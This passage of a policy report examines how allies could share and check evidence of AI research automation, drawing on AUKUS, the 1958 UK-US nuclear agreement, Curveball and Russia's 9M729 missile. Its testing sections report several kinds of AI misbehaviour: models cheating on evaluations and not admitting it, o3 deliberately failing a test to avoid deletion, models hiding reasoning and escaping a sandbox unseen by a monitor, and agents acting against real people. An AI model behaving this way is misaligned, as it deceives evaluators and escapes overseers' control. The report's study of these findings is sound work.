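The first pillar of AUKUS covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and the second covers other advanced military technology, including AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew a mixed group of drones, retrained the drones' target-recognition models in flight and exchanged models. They did share AI, but only small military systems that the governments had commissioned for a common purpose.

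American arms-export rules normally require a company to get a State Department licence before it sends defence equipment or related technical data abroad. Since 1 September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States send most of this material to one another without a licence. The material must stay within the three countries and must not be on a list of excluded technologies. The exemption can cover classified material, but the sender still has to follow the rules for protecting it. The Commerce Department, which controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, had already dropped most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024.

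The exemption can save months of paperwork for an American contractor that builds a military AI system with a British partner. It does much less for evidence about a commercial laboratory. If Company X's logs counted as defence technical data and AISI were an approved recipient, Company X could send the logs to London without a licence, but nobody could make it do so. The American government's own rules on sharing company secrets and classified assessments would also still apply.

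Most records of commercial AI research probably fall outside the arms-export rules, so the State Department's exemption does not affect them. The Commerce Department's relaxation is more relevant but easy to override. When the department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its order covered every foreign national, with no exception for AUKUS partners.

Britain and the United States announced a further defence partnership in September 2026, between the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the partnership aims to develop systems that work together, partly to protect critical infrastructure, and that the governments have published no timetable, budget or list of projects. British and Australian ministers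 also praised AUKUS for "boosting interoperability between partners" in the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations* (2026). Officials who work on interoperability have little reason to ask how fast research is going at OpenAI, because their job is to find out such things as whether an ally's drone can read their data.

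The submarine side of AUKUS is a better model for sharing secrets. Its agreement on naval nuclear propulsion lasts until 2075 and has an appendix of detailed provisions on "information, physical, and personnel security", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The three governments have published nothing comparable for AI.

### The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain. The two countries then worked separately, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The mutual defense agreement*). They resumed sharing nuclear information under an agreement signed on 3 July 1958, soon after Britain had successfully tested a thermonuclear weapon.

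The UK Government's *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1958) is far stronger than any of the AI documents. It says each side "will" share information, whereas the Prosperity Deal records only what the governments "intend" to do. Under the 1958 agreement, the two governments jointly decide what classified information they need for purposes such as planning their defence and assessing the atomic capabilities of potential enemies. A separate provision covers weapon design. But the agreement also lets each government withhold anything if it considers the transfer an unreasonable risk to its own security.

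#### How the joint working groups operate

Joint working groups handle much of the technical exchange. Their members come mainly from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. UK Parliament's *Mutual defence agreement* contains a list that a defence minister gave Parliament in the 1990s. Its 17 subjects include warhead physics, nuclear materials and the computer codes that simulate a weapon.

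The details of their work are secret, but a simple example shows why such a group is useful. Suppose both countries want to know how an ageing explosive will behave, and each has its own samples, simulation code and specialists. If they work separately and get the same answer, both have more reason to trust it. If the answers differ, at least one side has made a mistake, and they can compare assumptions until they find it.

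Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior official for nuclear policy at the British Ministry of Defence, similarly told a House of Lords committee that few people are qualified to do this research, so it is very valuable to have two distinct scientific communities bringing "fresh perspectives" to each other's problems (International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024)).

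The laboratories also lend each other staff, including senior managers, which has given them a deep understanding of how the other side works, according to Sandia Lab News (2023). By 2017, the two countries had jointly studied how to verify nuclear disarmament for 15 years and had recorded which approaches might work and which would not (US Department of Energy, 2017).

A group's subject has to be specific. "Energetic materials", which include explosives, was one of the 17 subjects. Yet when Pantex, the American plant that assembles warheads, hosted an explosives workshop with British specialists, one of its managers said the working groups had "only slightly touched on explosive manufacturing". A joint group on "AI" could easily meet for years without discussing how to measure the speed of research.

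A group devoted to that question would have helped greatly with Company X. Its British members would have seen the withheld figures on experiment times and computing power, and could have asked their American colleagues how they had separated the effect of the extra computing power from that of the agents. If the two sides disagreed, they could have quickly found out why. Britain could not have learned from the tearline that there was anything to disagree about.

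#### Why the model is hard to copy

Governments control the knowledge that the working groups exchange. They paid for the weapons research, and American law makes weapon designs secret from the moment somebody creates them. The American government can therefore show Britain a warhead calculation without anyone else's agreement, which it cannot do with OpenAI's agent records.

The 1958 agreement did cover one case of knowledge held by a private company. The United States promised to authorise a "person", defined to include corporations, to sell Britain a complete submarine reactor plant and the classified information needed to design, build and run it. Westinghouse sold the plant to Rolls-Royce, and it powered HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear submarine. The sale is closer to the AI case, but Westinghouse had developed the reactor for the US Navy and made money from the sale. An AI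 company that opened its records to an ally would expose research it had funded itself, probably for no payment, and a leak could help its competitors.

Britain also had its own weapons programme, and Pitt-Rashid told the committee that the agreement was premised on Britain's status as an independent nuclear power. Britain gains more from the exchange than the United States does, but it contributes expertise, and about 7,000 people work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment's main site. The British government has no frontier AI laboratory. AISI can test other organisations' models, but it cannot train a comparable model to check whether it gets the same speedup. Google DeepMind could train one, but it is owned by an American company.

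Under the agreement, neither government guarantees that the information it sends is accurate or complete. Britain's own expertise also makes this term acceptable, because its weapons laboratories can test what they receive. An ally that received a figure for the speed of AI research on the same terms would have no comparable way to check it.

### A joint project to build frontier AI

If governments owned the laboratory, they would not need a company's permission to share its records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. Access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to join. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment based on the results, and later bring in the remaining projects.

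Belfield wanted to make frontier AI safer and more legitimate, but the project could also solve much of the evidence problem. If British and American researchers worked in the same laboratory, the British researchers could see for themselves how much of the work AI agents were doing. The two governments would still need rules about who could read the records, but they could write those rules before the project produced anything alarming.

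The evidence already exists in companies' laboratories, but a pilot would produce evidence only about itself. It could reveal little about automation at OpenAI or Anthropic unless those companies joined. Belfield acknowledged that the proposed institutions might take years or decades to build, which is too long for an ally worried about research that is speeding up over months.

AI research automation could also weaken the case for the project. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending heavily on computing power, and that the cost would put frontier training beyond almost every company. He concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Better algorithms are one of the main things automated researchers would look for. If they succeeded, a company could do more with the chips it had and would have less reason to join a government project.

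### What an annex would need

A more modest option is to add an annex on AI research automation to an existing agreement. The 1958 agreement has the best clauses to copy, but it covers only atomic energy. The institutes' 2024 memorandum covers the right subject and people, but it has no legal force, so an annex to it would need its own.

The annex would have to cover evidence about the partners' own companies. The purposes in the 1958 agreement cover potential enemies and the partners' own weapons, so copying them would leave out most of what Britain needs to know about AI. The annex should also specify when a government must notify its partner. For example, the duty could apply once AI agents completed half of a laboratory's research tasks unaided, counted by an agreed method, or once research had doubled in speed within a year.

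The receiving ally would need its own copy of the data behind the conclusion. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) is a useful model because it extended the 1958 exchange to related export-controlled technical data and sensitive unclassified information. It also counts British material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE as classified, which would suit many of AISI's test results. The governments signed it in July 2024, and it entered into force on 14 November, according to East Carolina University's library record for the *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*. An annex therefore need not take years once the two sides agree on the text.

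The 1958 agreement lets the sender specify which categories of people can see its information. The annex could likewise list cleared staff at AISI and CAISI as a permitted category from the start, so British intelligence agencies would not have to ask Washington each time they wanted a tester's opinion.

Company data would be the hardest part to negotiate. Companies could consent in advance to sharing it, perhaps in the agreements under which they already give CAISI their models. They would presumably want a promise that nobody would publish their methods or pass them to a competitor, and the 2024 amendment already has rules on intellectual property and review before publication. If companies refused, Congress could give officials authority to share the data anyway. As a precedent, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to make the 1958 agreement possible.

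The governments would also have to agree on what Britain could do with the evidence. The 1958 agreement limits most shared information to defence planning. A similar limit would stop British ministers from using a warning to justify a law on frontier AI. Washington might well want that limit, since CAISI has been told to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. The governments could compromise by letting ministers rely on the evidence in private but requiring American consent before they cite it to Parliament.

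Finally, the annex should be hard to abandon quickly. A 1950 policy statement in the US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* promised a "full and frank interchange" of military secrets but let either government exclude any newly developed field by notifying the other. A government would be tempted to exclude a new field like AI research automation. The original text of the 1958 agreement was firmer, because after the first ten years either side could end the exchange of information only at the end of a five-year term, with a year's notice. An annex with that rule, and no link to trade talks, would at least have survived the quarrel that stalled the Prosperity Deal.

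Britain could not enforce even a binding annex in court. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the governments settle disagreements about the 1958 agreement only by consulting each other. The United States is unlikely to accept a stronger way of settling disputes for AI. A binding annex would mainly affect officials in Washington. It would give CAISI staff standing authority to warn AISI, and a colleague who wanted to stop a warning would have to give a reason.

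## Why would allies not take the evidence on trust?

Even if a binding annex gave AISI's staff the right to see American evidence, they would still have to decide whether to believe it. Allied governments have faced that decision before, over secret evidence of weapons programmes. In 2002 and 2003 several accepted evidence about Iraq that turned out to be false. NATO members took from 2014 to 2018 to conclude that American evidence about a Russian missile was correct.

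### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany began telling German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. American officials knew him by the codename Curveball. Germany's Federal Intelligence Service questioned him at length, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, and sent the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers question him. They sometimes said he would refuse to talk to Americans, and at other times that he spoke no English. An American official who met him for a medical evaluation in May 2000 noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English.

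Nobody in Washington took responsibility for checking him. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that the defence officials who handled his reports saw their unit as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge the source. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, the analysts explained it away by speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They had badly underestimated Iraq's biological programme before the 1991 Gulf War, which made them more willing to believe the worst.

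In October 2002 the American agencies concluded in a joint estimate, with high confidence, that Iraq "has" biological weapons. The commission found that this conclusion rested almost entirely on Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Yet the analysts attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", counting three other informants who had each supplied a single report. American and foreign officers had already judged one of the three a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about him in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three retracted his story in 2003.

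Foreign services also seemed to confirm Curveball's reporting, but as far as the CIA could tell, they had only assessed one man's story and found it credible. At a meeting in 2001, every service present judged the core of his reporting reliable, and a CIA official cited this in a December 2002 memorandum on his reliability. The same memorandum noted that one of those services had declined to give details of any sources who might corroborate him. One of the services had told the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it continued to back his reports officially.

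A CIA division chief recalled that, over lunch in the autumn of 2002, a German official called Curveball "crazy", worried that he was a fabricator, and warned that Germany would deny all this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. Senior CIA officials later disagreed about who had heard the warning.

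On 20 December Germany again refused to let the Americans question Curveball, but agreed that they could use his information in public. Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, used it at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. He showed illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described an accident that had killed 12 Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for both, and nobody had told Powell about the doubts. Other world leaders repeated the charge, according to a later Los Angeles Times investigation. After the invasion American analysts pointed to two captured trailers as proof of the programme. When shown photographs, Curveball identified components like those he had described, so his word was being used to support the evidence that was meant to corroborate it. Investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA did not interview him until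 a year after the invasion, and withdrew his reports in May 2004.

Britain also received the story second-hand, and Lord Butler's official review of July 2004 found that it had changed on the way. In a passage reproduced by The Independent, Butler concluded that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) would have received correct reports if it had had direct access to the source from 2000. The main evidence that Iraq held recently produced stocks of biological agent would then "not have existed", though there would still have been some evidence that Iraq could start production quickly. A summary of the review, published by the Acronym Institute, also mentions an "over-reliance" on dissident Iraqi sources. But SIS never issued another of the discredited reports behind Powell's speech, which it had also received, so that one did not reach British assessments.

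In a related case, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The American embassy in Rome obtained papers about the supposed sale in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its staff recognised them straight away as forgeries. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

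### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States later suspected Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, European allies had no inspectors' reports to consult. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) describes how they came to accept the American accusation.

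| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | The United States raises its concerns with Russia |
| January 2014 | It begins to brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | It publicly accuses Russia of a breach, without naming the missile |
| September 2014 | NATO calls on Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance" |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's Russian name, and NATO expresses serious concern about the missile |
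| July 2018 | NATO calls a breach "the most plausible assessment" |
| 30 November 2018 | The United States explains how Russia hid the breach |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO announces that the allies "have concluded" that the missile violates the treaty |

The process took almost five years. According to *The INF Treaty* (Kubiak, 2018), some European governments did not at first find the American evidence convincing, and Washington took more than three years to persuade its allies.

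#### What the United States held back

For most of that time the public had very little information. American officials did not confirm even the missile's Russian name until late 2017, as The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) notes. Allies presumably heard more in private, but nobody has published what the early briefings contained.

Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, finally described the deception in a press briefing. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either set of tests could have looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

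The argument depends on the same missile having been used in both sets of tests, and the briefing does not explain how American agencies knew that it was. According to Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia had kept demanding more information in order to learn how the United States had detected the breach. There was good reason to leave the explanation out, because the detail most likely to convince a sceptical ally would also have helped Russia most.

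#### What changed the allies' minds

Russia's changing story helped persuade the allies. Russian officials denied that the missile existed until the United States published its name, then admitted that it existed but denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. In July 2018 NATO said a breach was most likely, citing the lack of a credible Russian answer. Publishing the name let allies test Russia's honesty without learning anything about American sources.

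Better evidence probably helped too. Coats went to Brussels to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials in the last week of November, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). German intelligence also found the American evidence convincing.

But politics strongly influenced the timing of the joint finding. On 20 October President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which surprised even the British government. Allies led by Germany wanted one more attempt at diplomacy. On 4 December the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in return the foreign ministers declared Russia in "material breach", according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). Some ministers may have signed partly to secure those two months. The NATO statement is therefore good evidence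 that no ally was willing to dispute the American finding in public, but weaker evidence that every ally had examined it and agreed.

#### Did the Netherlands confirm the breach itself?

A week before the joint finding, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers told parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm the breach. Their letter, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2018), names the missile and gives its range as more than 500 kilometres, but contains no evidence.

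Two days later a member of parliament, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, asked whether this was Dutch intelligence or whether the Dutch had verified somebody else's. The foreign minister, Stef Blok, replied that the Dutch services had independent information, and that he could not say more without revealing how they worked. The exchange is in the parliamentary record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019). The Dutch Socialist Party (SP) complained that even members of parliament had seen no proof.

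The Netherlands probably had information of its own, because Blok's wording would have been badly misleading if his services had merely read an American file and agreed with it. But the public cannot tell whether the information came from a Dutch source or a third country, or how much of the American case it covered. The Dutch letter still had some value for other allies, because two governments with separate information are less likely to share a mistake. But those allies had to trust The Hague that its information was separate, just as they had to trust Washington on the original claim.

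In the same debate another member, Raymond de Roon, suggested that the United States wanted to be free to deploy such missiles against China. Blok dismissed this as beside the point, because Russia had broken the treaty whatever the Americans wanted. The British committee also rejected the claim that Washington had engineered the treaty's collapse, though a Foreign Office official told it that senior Americans had speculated in public about the military advantages of having such missiles outside Europe. De Roon's suspicion was reasonable, but it had no bearing on how far the missile could fly. A partner's motive to exaggerate is a good reason for an ally to check its claim, but not to assume the claim is false.

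### Why AI research automation invites more doubt

#### The originating state's motives

A warning about AI research automation would usually support a policy that the state giving it already favours. If the United States told the Netherlands that a Chinese laboratory had automated most of its research, the obvious response would be to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips and would lose sales, so a Dutch minister would have good reason to ask for proof. A warning about an American laboratory could justify keeping its models from foreigners, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

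The United States could also have reasons to play the evidence down. CAISI is supposed to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. If it assured AISI that automation at an American company was modest, AISI would have to consider whether CAISI was trying to prevent a British law.

Evidence can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The Company X tearline contained no false statements, but it omitted the increase in computing power. A British official who later learned of this might suspect that the Americans had reasons beyond confidentiality for leaving it out. Repeated omissions of this kind could damage trust as much as a false report.

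#### The companies' motives

Most of the data comes from companies that care how their progress looks. A laboratory that seems close to automating its research will find it easier to attract investors and staff, but it may also attract regulators and show competitors what is possible. The same company can therefore have reasons to exaggerate its progress to one audience and understate it to another. For example, Anthropic's public and confidential accounts of its speedup were consistent but would leave readers with different impressions.

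Intelligence analysts often give more weight to a statement that damages the person making it, and this helps a little in judging AI companies' claims. OpenAI gained nothing from admitting how often its agents fail at writing the code that serves models, so that figure is probably not a boast. But if a company has strong reasons both to overstate and to understate its figures, an ally can't discount them all by, say, a fifth. It would need to know which audience the company had in mind for each one.

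People can also change figures unintentionally when passing them on, as Butler found with the Iraqi reports. OpenAI's 46% success rate applies only to delegated tasks of a certain length, but an analyst might shorten it to "agents complete 46% of research tasks". A minister could then hear that AI does half of OpenAI's research, a much stronger claim that the company never made.

#### Several reports, one set of logs

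The closest parallel to Curveball is that every ally may be relying on the same few companies. Anthropic's speedup already appears in METR's assessment, White's letter to Parliament and commentary on both, all of which go back to Anthropic's internal records. METR's staff examined the material and formed their own view, but if the records were wrong in some systematic way, METR might well have repeated the error.

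How much several reports should persuade an ally depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a British official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the speed of research at a laboratory. The official then receives a report that is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%. Four such reports based on separate evidence would multiply the original odds by 81 and raise the probability to about 97%. If all four rest on the same company logs, they count as one report, and the official should stay at 56%.

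The official may be unable to tell which situation applies, because a tearline leaves out the sources. Britain could even get its own evidence back. Suppose AISI sends CAISI a company figure in confidence, an American agency uses it in a classified assessment, and Britain receives a tearline with the figure's origin removed. A British analyst could easily take this as American confirmation of what AISI had already reported. The analyst might have no way to check, whereas the American analysts in 2002 could have looked up how many of their reports came from Curveball.

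Separate laboratories do provide some independent evidence. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's records both show a sharp speedup, faulty logging at one company is a less likely explanation. But the two sets of records could still share a bias, for example if researchers at both companies withhold the tasks that agents do badly.

An ally would also find it harder to check the evidence independently, as the Netherlands did. Dutch intelligence could collect information on a Russian missile without offending an ally. Britain could hardly spy on OpenAI to check an American report about it, so any independent check would need the cooperation of the company or the American government. If the report were about a Chinese laboratory, British agencies would be free to look for their own evidence, but the American report might rest on one human source whom no ally can question.

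Allied analysts may be inclined to believe such a source. The rapid rise of Chinese models had already surprised intelligence agencies by June 2026, and analysts who have just underestimated a country may overcorrect, as American analysts did after underestimating Iraq.

### What it costs to wait for proof

The case against demanding proof is that it takes too long. When Washington first made its accusation public in 2014, Russia had been testing the missile for years. According to Coats, Russia completed the flight tests by 2015 and had fielded several battalions by late 2018. NATO reached its joint finding after Russia had deployed the missile. AI research could leave even less time. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some tasks in seven months, so an ally that spent a year checking a warning might confirm something long out of date.

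Partners also often act on assessments they trust without seeing the raw data. Wenande (2018), in *Denmark*, reported that Denmark's government backed the American analysis of the 9M729, apparently without claiming to have confirmed it separately. Trust is sometimes the better policy. Some European allies doubted American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the warnings were right. If an ally insists on proof every time, its partners may stop warning it early.

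This is a strong argument for acting on some warnings before checking them, but its strength depends on what the ally would have to do. Suppose the ally must give up 1 unit of value to take a precaution that would prevent a loss of 10 if the warning is true. The precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 10%. A measure that requires giving up 8 units to prevent the same loss is worth taking only above 80%. The official at 56% should therefore take the first measure at once and wait for better evidence before taking the second. An official who had mistaken one set of logs for four separate sources, and so believed the probability was 97%, would take both without waiting.

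Britain could act on the American government's word by rehearsing a crisis, strengthening its cyber defences and asking the company questions, and it would lose little if the warning was wrong. Forcing a laboratory to stop a training run, or joining a threat against a rival state, would be much harder to undo, as was the war that the Iraq evidence helped to justify.

Acting on trust also requires partners to share their doubts as well as their conclusions. The German service officially supported Curveball while one of its own officials privately called him a possible fabricator, so the CIA could not tell from the service's formal position what the Germans thought. An American agency could avoid part of this problem by adding a sentence to its tearline, such as "This judgement rests mainly on one company's records." That would reveal almost nothing about the source and stop an ally from counting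 the same evidence twice.

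## How could an ally check the evidence for itself?

A British official who thinks there is a 56% chance that AI has doubled a laboratory's research speed can take small precautions immediately, but needs better evidence before taking major ones. More reports from Washington might not provide it, because they could all rest on the same company records. Britain would therefore need to examine some evidence for itself.

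The evidence an ally should examine depends on which part of the warning it doubts. A warning that "AI has doubled the speed of research at Company X", for example, combines three claims: that the model can do certain research tasks, that the company relies on it for those tasks, and that AI progress at the company is faster as a result. Each claim could be false even if the ones before it are true. Researchers may not trust the model with work it could do. Even if they do rely on it, progress may not speed up, because if experiments already have to queue for processors, agents that write experiments faster will only lengthen the queue.

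An ally could establish what the AI can do by testing it, and how the company uses it from company records. It is harder to check how much AI has sped up the company's research, because that requires a comparison with how fast the company would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The table shows how much each method of checking would help.

| Method | Capability | Use | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
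| Rerunning tests on the model | Yes | No | No |
| Testing in a secure room | Yes, in more depth | No | No |
| Sampling company records on site | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Working in a joint team | Depends on its access | Depends on its access | Depends on its access |
| Comparing with the ally's own information | For models it can obtain | Rarely | Roughly, and late |

### Rerunning the tests

If CAISI reported that an unreleased model had completed 46% of a set of research tasks, AISI could try to repeat the result. It would need the tasks, the scoring rules, the software that turns the model into an agent, the limits on time and computing power, and the same version of the model. Its testers would start each task from scratch, score the result and read the record of what the model did. If any of these conditions differed, the score could change for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

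*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. The paper, written for RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers private evaluators, not governments, but the levels are just as useful for an ally.

- With black-box access, testers send the model requests and see its answers.
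- With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each token, and may be able to train it further on their own examples.
- With white-box access, they can inspect everything, including the weights (the numbers that training sets), the training data and the company's development documents.

Black-box access is enough to rerun a task, and grey-box access helps testers draw out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. But the types of access in the paper all cover the model and the systems around it, not records of how the company's own staff use it. Even an ally with the weights could not tell whether the company had delegated its research to the model.

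Deeper access also makes a model easier to steal. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as medium when testers can only send requests, because somebody could train an imitation on the answers, and as high when testers can read the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An ally that only wants to rerun tasks has no reason to ask for a copy of the weights.

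#### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose AISI reruns 50 tasks and the model completes 20 of them, or 40%. The 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.4, n is 50 and z is 1.96. It runs from about 28% to 54%. The result fits the claim of 46%, but it also fits a true rate of 30%, so Britain could not honestly tell ministers that it had confirmed the American figure. The test in the Company X tearline is vaguer still. A score of 13 out of 20 gives an interval from 43% to 82%.

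AISI would need about three times as many tasks to tell 46% from, say, 35%. If it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim and wants an 80% chance of catching a false one, the number of tasks is

((1.96√(0.46 × 0.54) + 0.84√(0.35 × 0.65)) / 0.11)²

or about 157. They have to be different tasks. Running the same 50 three times would show how consistent the model is on those 50, but little about how it would do on others. Somebody also has to establish how long each task takes a person. At three hours each, 150 tasks would take one specialist 450 hours, or more than 11 working weeks, before the model had attempted any of them.

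Even then, AISI would have checked CAISI's test, not OpenAI's published 46%, which applies to the tasks OpenAI's researchers chose to give their agents. A similar score on AISI's tasks could be a coincidence, so AISI would need a sample of OpenAI's own sessions to confirm the 46%.

#### How a score can mislead

A score can be too high because the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes a score, and warns that evaluators under pressure to work quickly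 may not have time to. If an ally reran a test and the model cheated in the same way without being caught, the ally would get the same wrong score and take it as confirmation.

A score can also be too low. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. A model that did this on research tasks would make automation look further off than it is. Testers with grey-box access could train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumped, though a jump might only mean that it had learned the test format.

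The choice of tasks also matters, because a test made up only of coding problems could confirm that a model is an excellent programmer and leave an ally with an exaggerated idea of its ability to do research. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and models are unusually good at those because reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check. METR added tasks that need judgement to its tests in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

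### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Testers catch many of these problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but this method is becoming less reliable. On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence about monitorability, or how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." The evidence comes from AISI's tests of models before release, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

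One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

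In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

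OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by its chief scientist, Pachocki, found that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. Perplexity is also one of the company's measures of progress, so an improvement that might prompt an American warning would also make that warning harder for Britain to check.

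An ally can still test capability under these conditions, because testers can check whether a program works even if the model didn't explain how it wrote it. But the ally loses an easy way to find out why a score is high or low. If a model solved a problem suspiciously fast, the testers would have to search its actions for a shortcut, change the task slightly and run it again. This makes testing a model on 150 tasks much more work. Without the model's explanations, a company's own logs are also harder to interpret, including any that it later shows to inspectors.

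### Testing in a secure room

If the company won't let its model leave the building, British testers could visit to test it. They might work in a room belonging to the company or to the American government, which already tests some models in classified environments. The testers would hand in their phones, bring their tasks on a drive for the hosts to inspect, and run them on a machine with no outside connection. The hosts would check the testers' notes before they left.

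Hurel and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including systems that block data export, a log of every session, security screening of testers, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. With those in place, a company might allow grey-box or even white-box access that it would not grant over the internet. Britain could then study the model in more depth but leave with little except the results.

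The ally's testers would still have to trust that the model they tested was the one the company used for research. The company could record a hash of the model's weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. If the testers could also take a hash from the company's research system and the two matched, the models would be the same. Without access to that system, the testers would have to rely on their hosts' assurance that they were.

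Britain would also risk revealing AISI's private tasks by running them on a company's machine. AISI keeps some of its tasks private so that companies cannot train models on them. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, dealt with a comparable problem. The observed country could inspect the visitors' aircraft to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply an aircraft itself (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An American host and a British tester could similarly agree in advance on the software, on who may see the tasks, and on wiping the machine afterwards.

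AISI might prefer to use its own facilities, but a company could reasonably hesitate. In August AISI reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its most dangerous tests and tightened its controls with help from the NCSC. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, says that AISI could then resume most of the paused tests. A British secure room would need to be good enough for an American company to trust, and AISI's openness about the incident probably makes that trust more likely.

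### Sampling the company's records

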